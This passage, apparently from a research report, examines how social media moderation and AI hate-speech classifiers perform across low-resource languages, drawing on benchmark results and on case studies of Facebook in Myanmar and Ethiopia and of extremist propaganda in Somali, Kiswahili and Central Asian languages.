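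Shahid and colleagues note that companies moderate video largely through text such as captions, subtitles and transcripts. Meta's routing software used only the English caption of the Igbo video described earlier. Speech with no caption has to be transcribed before it can be classified, and both steps can miss threats. If a transcript preserves a threat 70% of the time and the classifier catches 70% of the threats it receives, the system catches 49% of threats. Live video is even harder to moderate because the transcript has to be ready while people are still watching.

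### Precision and recall when harm is rare

To show how these weaknesses affect users, precision and recall need a third measure beside them, the false-positive rate. As formulas:

- precision = hateful posts flagged ÷ all posts flagged
- recall = hateful posts flagged ÷ all hateful posts
- false-positive rate = harmless posts flagged ÷ all harmless posts

F1 combines the first two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

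Tonneau and colleagues estimated that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, 100,000 posts would contain 290 hateful ones. The table compares two classifiers using illustrative recall and false-positive rates, not measurements of any real system.

| | Well-served language | Poorly served language |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
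| Hateful posts flagged | 232 | 145 |
| Hateful posts missed | 58 | 145 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 997 | 2,991 |
| Precision | 19% | 4.6% |

Harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by more than 300 to one, so even the better classifier is wrong about four of every five posts it flags. The worse classifier is wrong about 19 in 20. If a platform removed everything the worse classifier flagged, it would delete about 21 harmless posts for each hateful one and still leave half of the hateful posts online.

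The second column is plausible. In the Twitter audit, about half of hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of the classifiers' scores, so removing that 3.2% would give a precision of about 4.5%.

Published tests usually show far better results, mainly because researchers use test sets with a much higher share of harmful posts than platforms have. In a test set where half the posts are hateful, the first classifier in the table would have a precision of 99%. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic, 2025) tested four models on 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, 51% of them toxic. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 94% and a recall of 58%. If only 0.29% of the comments had been toxic, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 4%. Toxic comments are more common than hateful tweets,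 so precision on the platforms would be somewhere between 4% and 94%. Adding a short description of the video raised GPT-4.1's recall to 69% and hardly changed its precision, which suggests that some misses came from missing context rather than poor knowledge of the languages.

On ordinary tweets, the best public classifiers performed poorly in every language, but to different degrees. Average precision, which summarises precision across every setting from strict to lax, was 0.31 for French, 0.28 for Spanish, 0.11 for English, 0.08 for Arabic and 0.02 for Turkish. English scored well below French despite having more training data than any other language. These differences may partly reflect the share of hateful posts in each language, since average precision tends to rise with that share. GPT-5.1 had high recall only at very low precision.

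### Three tests of hate-speech detection

On the African languages in *AfriHate*, the best fine-tuned classifier had an average F1 of 78 across the three categories, with scores ranging from 63 in Algerian Arabic to 91 in Kiswahili. GPT-4o averaged about 62 with no examples in the prompt and about 71 with 20. The researchers gathered most of the tweets with keyword lists, so hateful and abusive tweets are much more common in the dataset than in a normal feed, and all of these scores would be lower on a real platform.

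*SEAHateCheck* consists of short sentences that each test one skill. For instance, a hateful sentence with a swear word is paired with a harmless one that also contains a swear word. Native speakers approved 13,579 sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and Ng and colleagues added an earlier set in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the English of Singapore. OpenAI's o3 did best, with F1 scores of 80 to 89 across the eight languages. Several smaller open models scored in the fifties in Tagalog and Tamil. Most models caught open threats and slurs. They did much worse on sentences that negate a hateful statement or quote one to condemn it, and often classified these as hate.

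Fine-tuning on up to 5,000 labelled posts per language raised the Tagalog scores of eight of the nine open models. It also lowered several scores in Indonesian and Mandarin, so extra training data has to resemble the posts the classifier will screen.

Sabadin and colleagues published the third test in October 2026. They ran five open systems in eleven languages and asked whether each could rank hateful sentences that contain no slurs above harmless sentences that resemble hate. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork. They compared the systems with individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system fell reliably short. Some of the results for the three guard models are:

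| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The two larger models improved greatly in nine languages but hardly at all in Arabic and Hindi. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew with capability, from about 0.2 to about 0.3, even though PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi.

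Two of the three authors, Sabadin and Harding, work for Tuteliq, which makes software for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises the company. Their paper argues that systems should judge what a message does rather than which words it contains, an approach Tuteliq uses. However, they tested no Tuteliq products, used public sentences and released their code.

The test has other weaknesses. Developers built the guard models to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the test probably understates the gap for low-resource languages. Three of the four combinations that passed were in French, where native speakers had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst language, but PolyGuard's rates of missed hate differed by up to 39 percentage points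 between languages, compared with the 13 that chance would produce.

### Data scarcity or company priorities

The specialists whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed accepted that data is scarce, but many blamed companies for keeping it scarce. Platforms hold enormous numbers of posts in Tamil and Kiswahili, but outsiders can study few of them. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers search public posts, and TikTok limits its research access to the United States and Europe. One researcher who works on Kiswahili said the language of incitement had changed in Kenya. During the violence around the 2007 election, people used *madoadoa* ("spots") against other groups, and by 2022 they had adapted a line from a popular song. The researcher had no access to the posts, old or new, that would show how the change happened.

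The researchers' argument is also about money. A former Meta employee said that its safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. The Quechua linguist said that Google proposed unpaid work when approached about building better data. The researchers describe all this as a continuation of colonialism, in which companies take data from poorer countries and give little protection in return. They also argue that competition to build ever larger general models leads companies to neglect grammar-based methods, which need less data.

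This is testimony from 22 people and includes no budgets. Only four of them had worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok, and many of the others would benefit from more funding for local research. Still, the argument is convincing for a language as large as Kiswahili. People write plenty of posts in it, and *AfriHate* shows that a grant-funded project can label thousands of them. The argument is less convincing for Quechua, which people seldom write, because even a company that wanted to moderate it well would have to wait for enough text.

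### Whether larger models will close the gap

Meta expects its new AI systems to overcome much of this problem. It says they can add capacity in any language as needed and adapt to regional slang, code words and emoji meanings. If one model works in every language, a platform no longer needs a separate set of labelled posts for each.

There is good evidence that large language models have closed part of the gap between languages. Earlier research found that chatbots were much more likely to give unsafe answers in low-resource languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated that test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the gap had largely closed for the leading ones, in languages that included Bengali, Kiswahili and Javanese. The test measured how models answer, not how they judge other people's posts, but a model can hardly refuse a dangerous request in Javanese without detecting the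 danger. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Kiswahili, isiZulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, though every model did better in English than in African languages on average. Large models also help where labelled examples are scarcest. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful Yorùbá tweets was 53, far above that of the fine-tuned classifiers.

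Other recent results suggest the opposite. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) compared methods in 14 languages, and fine-tuned models beat every zero-shot model, including GPT-4o. Labelled examples therefore still helped, though GPT-4o is now an old model and the newest ones may do better. In its makers' own tests, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a small guard model released in November, scores close to its English level in Arabic and the European languages. But it misses 22% of harmful responses in Hindi, compared with under 5% in English. Those tests rely heavily on translated chatbot conversations, which may be why the Arabic results are so much better than in the October test of implicit hate.

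Abdullahi and colleagues tested two sizes of the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard and found that both did worse in African languages than in English. When both the conversation and the rules were in an African language instead of English, the smaller model's F1 fell from 97 to 78 and the larger model's fell from 95 to 52. When only the conversation was in an African language, the smaller model scored 85 and the larger 81, so most of the larger model's loss came from the translated rules. A platform can avoid that loss by keeping its rules in English. Some of the remaining loss may be due to bad translations of the conversations rather than weak models.

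The gap widened with capability in the October test, but this is compatible with the fairly even scores of o3, a far more powerful model, in *SEAHateCheck*. The smallest guard model did little better than guessing in most languages, which left little room for a gap. Better models then improved first in the languages with the most data. Even stronger models may let the other languages catch up, in which case the widening is temporary. But a platform that checks hundreds of millions of posts a day will probably use small, cheap models for most of them, so its users may not get the best models' performance for some time.

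### Harmless posts that look harmful

A classifier that relies on surface features misses hate that contains no familiar insult and flags harmless posts that contain one. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences in the October test, more than in any other language. It also missed 16% of the implicit hate in Arabic, almost three times its rate in any other language except Hindi.

Shahid and colleagues cite reports that platforms removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech and hid Arabic posts about Palestine. Training data can cause such errors. A Meta employee explained that Western news mostly mentions "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") in stories about terrorism, so a model trained on that news associates the phrase with violence, although Arabic speakers use it to express everyday joy and sorrow. More data alone won't fix these errors. Even in English, the language with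 the most data, classifiers marked tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets, according to research that Sabadin and colleagues review.

Classifiers are especially likely to flag replies that argue against hate, because those replies often quote it. The small Qwen3Guard model flagged about 65% of such replies. During a campaign of ethnic abuse, a platform that used this model could delete the rebuttals and leave up the original posts if those were in coded language.

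All three guard models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences in Latin-script Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more implicit hate in Hindi than in any other language. A platform that reported only wrongful removals would conclude that it treated these users best. Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use models trained on their data to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should check the results. For many of their 15 languages, platforms would first have to hire such speakers.

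## Campaigns of ethnic hatred in Myanmar and Ethiopia

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. Soldiers killed civilians and burned villages, and about 700,000 Rohingya fled the country. A UN fact-finding mission found enough evidence to investigate senior officers for genocide. Before and during the operations, the army ran a covert campaign on Facebook in Burmese, which few of the company's reviewers could read.

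Facebook faced similar accusations over the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, which began in November 2020. The evidence from the two countries differs, although people often cite them together as proof of what weak moderation can lead to. Investigators traced a large network in Myanmar to the army, while the hatred in Ethiopia came from several sides, much of it from people who posted openly.

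### The army's covert pages

Facebook began to dismantle the Myanmar network in August 2018, when it removed 52 pages and 19 accounts that almost 12 million people followed. Six of the pages were connected to people and organisations that Facebook was banning, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and an army television network. The other 46 looked like independent sources of news and opinion but covertly pushed the army's messages, according to Facebook (2018).

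In October Facebook removed 13 more pages after The New York Times shared its findings, and in December it removed another 425. Many looked apolitical, with names such as "Beauty and Classic", "Young Female Teachers" and "Let's Laugh Casually". A page of jokes can attract people who would never follow the army, and its operators can then show them whatever they like.

Hundreds of Myanmar military personnel ran a Facebook campaign in shifts from bases near the capital, according to a press account in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic highly secretive Facebook campaign*. They created troll accounts and news and celebrity pages, timed posts for when most people were online, and flooded the pages with incendiary comments. These details come from five anonymous people.

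The evidence that the army controlled the pages is stronger. It comes from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that prepares evidence for criminal trials and has received data from Facebook. IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined the activity of 43 of the removed pages from July to December 2017. The pages often had creators, administrators or editors in common, and several often posted the same material, sometimes within minutes of each other. They also posted from shared IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, and Dawn reports that the army used those addresses too.

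The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar found thousands of posts that met its definition of hate speech and presented the Rohingya as a threat to Buddhism and to Myanmar's other ethnic groups. Time describes a widely shared post that repeated the army's false claim that Rohingya villagers had burned down their own houses. The campaign continued while soldiers were burning those villages.

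Hatred also spread openly. According to the fact-finding mission's report to the United Nations, Min Aung Hlaing posted on Facebook in September 2017 that "the Bengali population exploded" and that "aliens" had tried to seize land. Calling the Rohingya "Bengali" implies that they are foreigners. Buddhist nationalist groups had spread similar material for years, and more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups regularly posted hatred of Muslims or the Rohingya. Exposing the covert network earlier would therefore have removed only part of the hatred.

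### How few reviewers read Burmese

In 2009, less than 1% of Myanmar's people had a smartphone or home internet. By 2018, about 20 million were online, and most of them used the internet mainly through Facebook, which came preinstalled on most phones. The company had no staff or office in the country.

Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese-language reviewers. It had 60 by August, or one for every 330,000 users, and 99 by November. Much of this hiring came after most of the Rohingya refugees had left Myanmar.

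Local organisations had been warning Facebook since 2012, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy. One person told BSR that Facebook seemed to have outsourced moderation to groups like theirs. Time reported that concerns about possible fake accounts went back to 2015. UN investigators repeatedly reported a post calling for the murder of a human rights worker, but Facebook took it down only after they found a personal contact at the company, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018). Other users soon reposted it.

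Local habits made posts harder to remove. Most people in Myanmar shared posts by copying and pasting the text instead of pressing the "share" button, so deleting the original left the copies up. BSR also reported that many users had between two and six accounts.

More Burmese-speaking reviewers would not have solved everything, because until July 2018 Facebook generally made false stories less prominent instead of deleting them. A reviewer who recognised a fabricated story about the Rohingya might have had no rule for removing it unless it also contained hate speech or a threat. Still, the people BSR interviewed were more worried about enforcement than about the rules. BSR kept editorial control of its assessment but did not audit how well Facebook's processes worked.

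### Two encodings for one script

Unicode, the international standard for storing text as numbers, gives each character its own number. Most people in Myanmar instead used Zawgyi, a font with its own encoding, which gives some of the same numbers to different characters.

The two systems also store characters in different orders. In written Burmese, the vowel *e* goes to the left of its consonant. Zawgyi stores the vowel first, as on the screen, while Unicode stores the consonant first. Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* explains that Zawgyi also uses several code points for what should be one character, because it encodes some modified forms separately.

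A reader with the wrong font sees garbled text. Software stores the same slur as one string of numbers in Zawgyi and another in Unicode, so a list of banned words in Unicode will miss a word typed in Zawgyi, and a classifier trained on one encoding learns little about the other. Google had the same problem with search because most queries from Myanmar arrived in Zawgyi and did not match the Unicode text in its index, according to a conference presentation by Carr, Hoffman and Swartz.

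Software can convert one encoding into the other, but it must first detect which one a post uses. The code points alone are not enough to tell, because the same sequence can make sense in both. *Integrating autoconversion* (LaGrow and Pruzan, 2019) describes how Facebook's engineers trained a model on text in both encodings to estimate how likely each sequence of code points is in Zawgyi and in Unicode. Very short posts probably contain too little text for a reliable estimate.

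In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Facebook's reply to BSR, Warofka (2018) writes that Zawgyi made automatic detection and user reporting harder and reduced support for Myanmar's other languages. Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi to new users in 2018, too late to affect the violence of 2017. It then adapted its hate-speech classifiers to Zawgyi text and, in 2019, added converters to Facebook and Messenger.

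Software faced obstacles besides encoding. People told BSR that there was too little translated Burmese text to train good systems. Reuters found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a call to kill every "kalar", a slur for Muslims, into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

Facebook's software found little Burmese hate speech in 2017. In the last quarter of that year, Facebook found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it, compared with 24% worldwide. By the third quarter of 2018, when it acted on about 64,000 items in Myanmar, the share had risen to 63%, compared with 52% worldwide. Myanmar's share passed the global average in less than a year, which suggests that neglect explained much of the earlier gap.

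However, these percentages do not measure recall, the share of all hateful posts that the software finds. If Facebook removes 100 hateful posts and its software found 63 of them, Facebook may have missed 50 others or 5,000. The percentage can also rise because users file fewer successful reports.

### What is known about the effect on violence

There is little doubt about who ran the covert pages or what they posted, but their effect on the violence is much less certain. In March 2018 the fact-finding mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission was more careful in its written report that year. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and asked for an independent study of how far posts had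 led to violence. BSR wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood".

IIMM's later work studied the network rather than its effects, so it did not settle the question. The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) quotes the investigators as saying the pages could reach "an audience of millions". That describes the pages' potential audience, not how many people changed their minds or acted.

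Timing is also weak evidence that posts encouraged violence. On 24 and 25 August 2017, interactions roughly tripled in a Facebook group of 55,000 supporters of Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement. Rohingya militants attacked government forces on those days, shortly before the army's operations. The posts may have encouraged violence, but members may also have been reacting to the news.

Myanmar's army was the main perpetrator, and the UN mission found that its commanders had effective control over their soldiers. The army could probably have carried out the operations without Facebook. The posts are more likely to have influenced civilians, some of whom took part in the attacks, and a wider public that might otherwise have objected. A study could test this by comparing civilian violence in places with more and less exposure to the pages, but it would need detailed local data. In 2018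 Facebook could not give the mission figures on hate speech even for the country as a whole.

### Myanmar after the reforms

The army was behind another network of fake accounts before the November 2020 election. The accounts mostly praised the army and attacked the governing party. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found only a few hostile posts about Muslims and the Rohingya. Better moderation may explain the change of subject, but the election also gave the army a different reason to post.

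The best recent evidence on moderation comes from Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international human rights law to allow or require their restriction. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Researchers watched each post for a month, reported those that remained, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report:

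| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still up |
|---|---|---|
| After one month, before any report by the group | 132 | 100 |
| After reports | 3 | 97 |
| After appeals | 13 | 84 |

The first row suggests progress, since only a fifth of the hateful tweets in the Twitter audit described earlier disappeared within five months. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies chose posts very differently. Some users may also have deleted their own posts.

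The reporting system did much worse. Most rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after a report, or exactly 156 hours after an appeal, whereas Facebook accepted reports at varied times. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook closes some reports automatically when a deadline passes, but batch processing could produce the same pattern. If Facebook does close reports this way, it does the most harm in languages that software handles poorly, because user reports are the main alternative to automated detection there.

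The study did not test any other language, so it cannot show that Burmese speakers get worse service than English speakers. It also provides little evidence about direct incitement. The researchers reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the sample, and only 1% of the remaining posts called for imminent violence. Three-quarters contained slurs or mockery, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat.

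Meta has reduced enforcement worldwide. In January 2025 it said it would focus automated enforcement on illegal and severe violations. It removed 12.2 million items for hateful conduct in the second half of 2024 and 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The share it found before users reported them fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%. Meta publishes these figures only for the whole world, so outsiders cannot tell whether enforcement fell more in Burmese than in English. In its 2018 *OHCHR Myanmar report*, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar had asked platforms for regular, detailed data on removals and complaints.

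### The war in Tigray

In the war, which lasted until November 2022, Ethiopia's federal government fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which governed Tigray. The government's allies included militias from the Amhara region and troops from Eritrea. Most of the best-documented posts are in Amharic, the working language of the federal government. Outsiders know much less about posts in Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya, but this does not mean that there was less hatred in those languages.

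Some of the posts came from people in power. In November 2021 Facebook removed a post in which Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed urged citizens to "bury" the TPLF. In February 2022 the Tigray government's communications office used its official page to tell federal soldiers to turn their guns on Abiy's group or die. According to the Oversight Board, reviewers who spoke Amharic, the language of the post, mistakenly found no violation, and Meta removed it only after a special team for Ethiopia looked at it.

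In June 2021 Facebook removed a covert network that posted mainly in Amharic, supported Abiy's party and criticised its opponents. Facebook linked it to people associated with the Ethiopian government's Information Network Security Agency. This is the clearest Ethiopian parallel to the Myanmar pages, though Facebook described political promotion and criticism rather than a campaign of ethnic hatred.

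Ordinary users and Ethiopians abroad contributed as well. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes organised, state-led efforts to manage the story of the conflict, in which the diaspora also took part. Supporters of both sides living abroad ran hashtag campaigns on Twitter, often with ready-made messages for others to post. Much of this was genuine, open activism, so it falls outside the definition of an influence operation.

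Amnesty International concluded in *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) that Meta had contributed to human rights abuses against Tigrayans. It criticised the company for investing too little in moderation and responding slowly to warnings. It also argued that Facebook's ranking system, which favours posts that provoke reactions, had spread hatred to more people. The ranking problem is separate from the moderation gap, since ranking can promote hateful posts in English too, although weak moderation leaves more such posts to promote.

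Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor in the Ethiopian city of Bahir Dar. In October 2021, Facebook posts showed his photograph and made accusations against him. His family reported the posts, but gunmen killed him in November, before Facebook had taken action. His son later joined a lawsuit against Meta in Kenya. The link between posts and violence is more specific here than in Myanmar, because the posts identified one man and he was murdered within weeks. But showing that Facebook led the killers to him would require evidence about them, such as whether they had seen the posts.

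Meta's ability to moderate Ethiopian languages was limited early in the war. Haugen told British legislators in October 2021 that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of the country's six main languages. The next month, Meta said it could review posts in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali. It also said it had acted on more than 92,000 items of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October, and had found about 98% of them before users reported them. Like the Myanmar figures, these exclude any hate speech that Meta missed.

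### Amharic fabrications in 2025

Fact-checkers were still complaining about false Amharic posts on Facebook after the war. In a 2025 article for Poynter, an American journalism institute, the fact-checker James Okong'o describes posts that falsely claimed Ethiopian troops had seized Assab, an Eritrean port on the Red Sea. Ethiopia lost the port when Eritrea seceded, and tension over access to it was rising. The posts used manipulated images and spread widely. Okong'o writes that they undermined efforts to calm the dispute, but offers no evidence of this and does not say who made them. They may have come from a government, a political group or somebody looking for attention.

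An Ethiopian journalist who had used Facebook's tool for finding suspicious posts since 2021 told Okong'o that it rarely detected false claims about the country's conflicts. In Amharic and Afaan Oromo, it mostly offered rumours or posts too vague to check. Okong'o says his team at the news agency AFP raised the general problem with Meta for more than three years without real progress.

The journalist blamed a failure to adapt the two languages for machine learning. That is now only partly true, because the *AfriHate* dataset contains labelled tweets in Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya. The labels may help a platform detect hate speech, but they will not help it recognise a false story about a port, because that requires knowing what happened there.

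### Adverts written to be rejected

Outsiders can rarely test moderation directly, because they would have to publish harmful posts. But Facebook reviews adverts before they run, so a researcher can submit one that plainly breaks the rules, wait for a decision, and withdraw it before anyone sees it.

In March 2022, Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, submitted eight adverts in Burmese to Facebook. The adverts used real examples of hate speech against the Rohingya from the UN fact-finding mission's report, and some called for killing. Facebook approved all eight.

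In June the group and its partners, the legal nonprofit Foxglove and the Ethiopian researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen, submitted 12 adverts in Amharic that called for violence against Ethiopian ethnic groups. Facebook approved all of them. Meta replied that it should not have approved the adverts and that it had invested heavily in safety in Ethiopia. The group then submitted two more, and Facebook approved those too.

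In the next test, before Kenya's August 2022 election, Global Witness and Foxglove submitted 20 adverts in Kiswahili and English, based on hate speech from earlier Kenyan elections. Facebook's software first rejected some of the English adverts for their grammar and profanity, but not for incitement, and Facebook approved them after small corrections.

Facebook also did poorly in later tests that included better-served languages. In late 2022 Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted 20 adverts with death threats against American election workers. Facebook approved 15, including a larger share of the threats in English than of those in Spanish. In South Africa in 2023, Global Witness and a local partner submitted ten xenophobic adverts in English, Afrikaans, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Facebook rejected only the English and Afrikaans versions of one advert. This fits the expectation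 that moderation is better in better-served languages, but the difference depends on a single advert. In February 2025, days before Germany's election, the campaign group Ekō submitted ten adverts in German that attacked Muslims and Jews, and Meta approved five.

Meta has responded to such tests by saying that the samples are tiny and that it also checks adverts after they start running. The first objection has some force. Even if the eight Burmese adverts had been a random sample of similar adverts, eight approvals would be compatible with a true approval rate as low as 69%. But the researchers picked extreme examples that should have been easy to catch, so Facebook would probably do worse on subtler ones. A later check might catch some adverts, but only after people had begun to see them.

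The tests show that Facebook's first review of adverts failed to stop obvious incitement in several languages, and in Amharic even after a warning. They do not show how often ordinary posts get through, because Facebook handles those differently. They are also poor evidence that moderation is worse in Burmese and Amharic than in English, because Facebook approved hateful adverts in English too. The results suggest that the review process was weak in every language, and perhaps weaker in some. A better test would submit several hundred matched adverts, with native speakers checking that each version was equally hateful.

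### Which claims the two cases support

There is good evidence that Facebook's moderation was weaker in Burmese. The company had few Burmese-speaking reviewers, its software struggled with the script, and in 2017 the share of hate speech it found before users reported it was smaller in Myanmar than worldwide. The evidence that a harmful campaign ran in the language is stronger for Myanmar than for almost anywhere else, because investigators had account data that linked the pages to the army.

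Neither the investigators nor Facebook has published evidence that the army chose Burmese because moderation was weak. Its audience alone would explain the choice, since it was addressing people in Myanmar, most of whom read Burmese. The army also returned with new accounts in 2020, after Facebook had hired more reviewers. Weak moderation probably made the campaign easier to run and helped it last longer, and the army may well have noticed that.

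In Ethiopia, the evidence for the first claim is mainly Haugen's testimony, the experience of fact-checkers and the failure to remove reported posts. Together this evidence is persuasive, but it includes no direct comparison with English. Harmful posts clearly circulated in Amharic, although the only covert network described here was more political than ethnic. The evidence on motive weighs against the third claim. Tigray's government wrote in Amharic to reach federal soldiers, and campaigners abroad often wrote in English to reach foreign governments and journalists, although Facebook and Twitter had more staff moderating English than any other language.

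## Extremist groups in Somali, Kiswahili and Central Asian languages

Al-Shabaab is an al-Qaeda affiliate that fights Somalia's government and has carried out major attacks in Kenya. It publishes much of its propaganda openly, so it is a good test of whether weak moderation helps such groups. *Under-Moderated, Unhinged and Ubiquitous* (Ayad, Harrasy and Abdullah A., 2022) describes two years of tracking al-Shabaab and Islamic State supporters on Facebook for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism.

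### Al-Shabaab's news pages on Facebook

In July and August 2020 the researchers reported 150 accounts that posted in Somali, Kiswahili or Arabic. Facebook removed them, and the researchers kept watching to see how the networks would recover. They used websites with known links to al-Shabaab to find Facebook pages, then collected the profiles that engaged with those pages. By June 2022 they had found 445 supportive profiles and 30 public pages, with 39,488 followers between them. Six of the pages backed Islamic State.

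The pages called themselves media outlets, publishers or blogs. One Arabic-language outlet promised coverage of Somalia and East Africa, and mixed ordinary regional news with al-Shabaab's statements. Facebook removed its page in September 2021, but the outlet returned, first as several personal profiles and then as a page. Outlets like this fit the definition of an influence operation better than an armed group's official videos do, because readers may not realise that the group is behind the news.

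Other pages hid almost nothing. In October 2021, one posted four official al-Shabaab videos with the group's logo, and they stayed up for months. Two official videos from 2016, one showing dead Kenyan soldiers, were still on Facebook six years later. Five users posted the same film of assassinations, which Facebook covered with a warning about violent images but did not remove.

Most of this material reached few people. The pages posted 850 videos in two years and drew about 450,000 views, or roughly 530 per video. Some videos drew far more, including a speech in which al-Shabaab's leader threatened election delegates, which had 88,000 views before Facebook removed it almost six months after the upload. Ayad and colleagues elsewhere give 41,200 as the highest figure for any video, so their view counts are best treated as approximate.

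They also used keywords to pick out 600 Kiswahili posts from only 33 accounts, and 168 of the posts called for violence. Some told Muslims to boycott Kenya's upcoming election. The keywords included the names of countries and extremist preachers, so the share of violent posts among everything these supporters wrote was probably lower than in this sample.

### How much of the failure was about language

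Ayad and colleagues blame weak moderation in East African languages. Facebook had published its rules in more than 60 languages, including Kiswahili and Arabic, but not in Somali. It removed the first 150 accounts once somebody reported them, which suggests that its main difficulty was finding them.

But their own findings suggest that the failure was also due to Facebook putting more effort into recognising Islamic State's material than al-Shabaab's. Islamic State's supporters posted in the same languages on the same platform, but had to disguise their videos to keep them online. If language alone explained the failure, both groups should have had an equally easy time. Official al-Shabaab videos open with a standard message and logo, so a reviewer who knew the logo could have recognised one in seconds without understanding Somali.

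The study also had no English comparison, and it covered only the accounts the researchers found, not those Facebook had already removed. It is good evidence that Facebook missed obvious terrorist material in Somali and Kiswahili, but weaker evidence that Facebook would have caught the same material in English.

### Later evidence from Somalia

Al-Shabaab kept using Facebook after 2022, but it also relied heavily on Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Online Frontline* describes the two platforms as the group's online priorities, alongside its imitation news sites and radio stations for rural areas with little internet access. When al-Shabaab attacked Buulo Mareer in Somalia in 2023, a Telegram account with ties to influential Facebook accounts reported the attack within minutes of the first gunshots, faster than the group's own news sites,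 according to GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology. GNET infers that the account holder knew of the attack in advance. Even a platform with good Somali moderation would struggle to remove such a post before it spread.

In September 2026, al-Qaeda's supporters were still active on both mainstream and smaller platforms, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *25 years after 9/11, al-Qaeda remains perennially online* (2026). Accounts shared clips from a new al-Qaeda video on the anniversary of the attacks.

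Meanwhile, legitimate Somali news organisations complain that platforms remove too much. According to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026), journalists told the Somali Journalists Syndicate that people had used coordinated false copyright claims to take down their work, sometimes demanding payment, and that these attacks intensified during opposition protests in Mogadishu in early 2026. Garowe Online (2026), a Somali news site, has objected to Facebook's restrictions on its content and to Meta's use of AI in moderation. It has an interest in the dispute, but the problem it describes is plausible, because al-Shabaab imitates news outlets and real outlets report on al-Shabaab. A reviewer or classifier that cannot understand Somali may leave up the imitation and remove the real report.

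### The Khorasan branch and its languages

Islamic State's Khorasan branch, founded in 2015, operates mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan and takes its name from a historical region that also covers much of Central Asia. Its main media outlet, Al-Azaim, expanded quickly in 2022. It launched English and Pashto magazines, both titled Voice of Khurasan. Valle and Firdous, in *Islamic State Khorasan Propaganda Targets New Audience with Release of Pashto Magazine*, found that their contents differed considerably. The Pashto magazine addressed readers in and around Afghanistan. In July 2022, a separate Tajik outlet appeared. Asia-Plus, in *Islamic State terror group launches new Tajik propaganda network* (2022), interpreted this as an attempt to segment the audience.

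Al-Azaim also published Uzbek books in the Latin alphabet used in Uzbekistan and a Tajik book in the Cyrillic alphabet used in Tajikistan, according to Asia-Plus' *ISIS-K trying to broaden its appeal in Central Asia*. Tajik is a form of Persian, which people in Afghanistan write in Arabic script, so a Cyrillic text is clearly meant for readers from the former Soviet Union. Webber (2022), in *A Post-Mortem Profile of Yusuf Tajiki*, found that a wider network of supporters on Telegram, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube also wrote mostly in Tajik Cyrillic.

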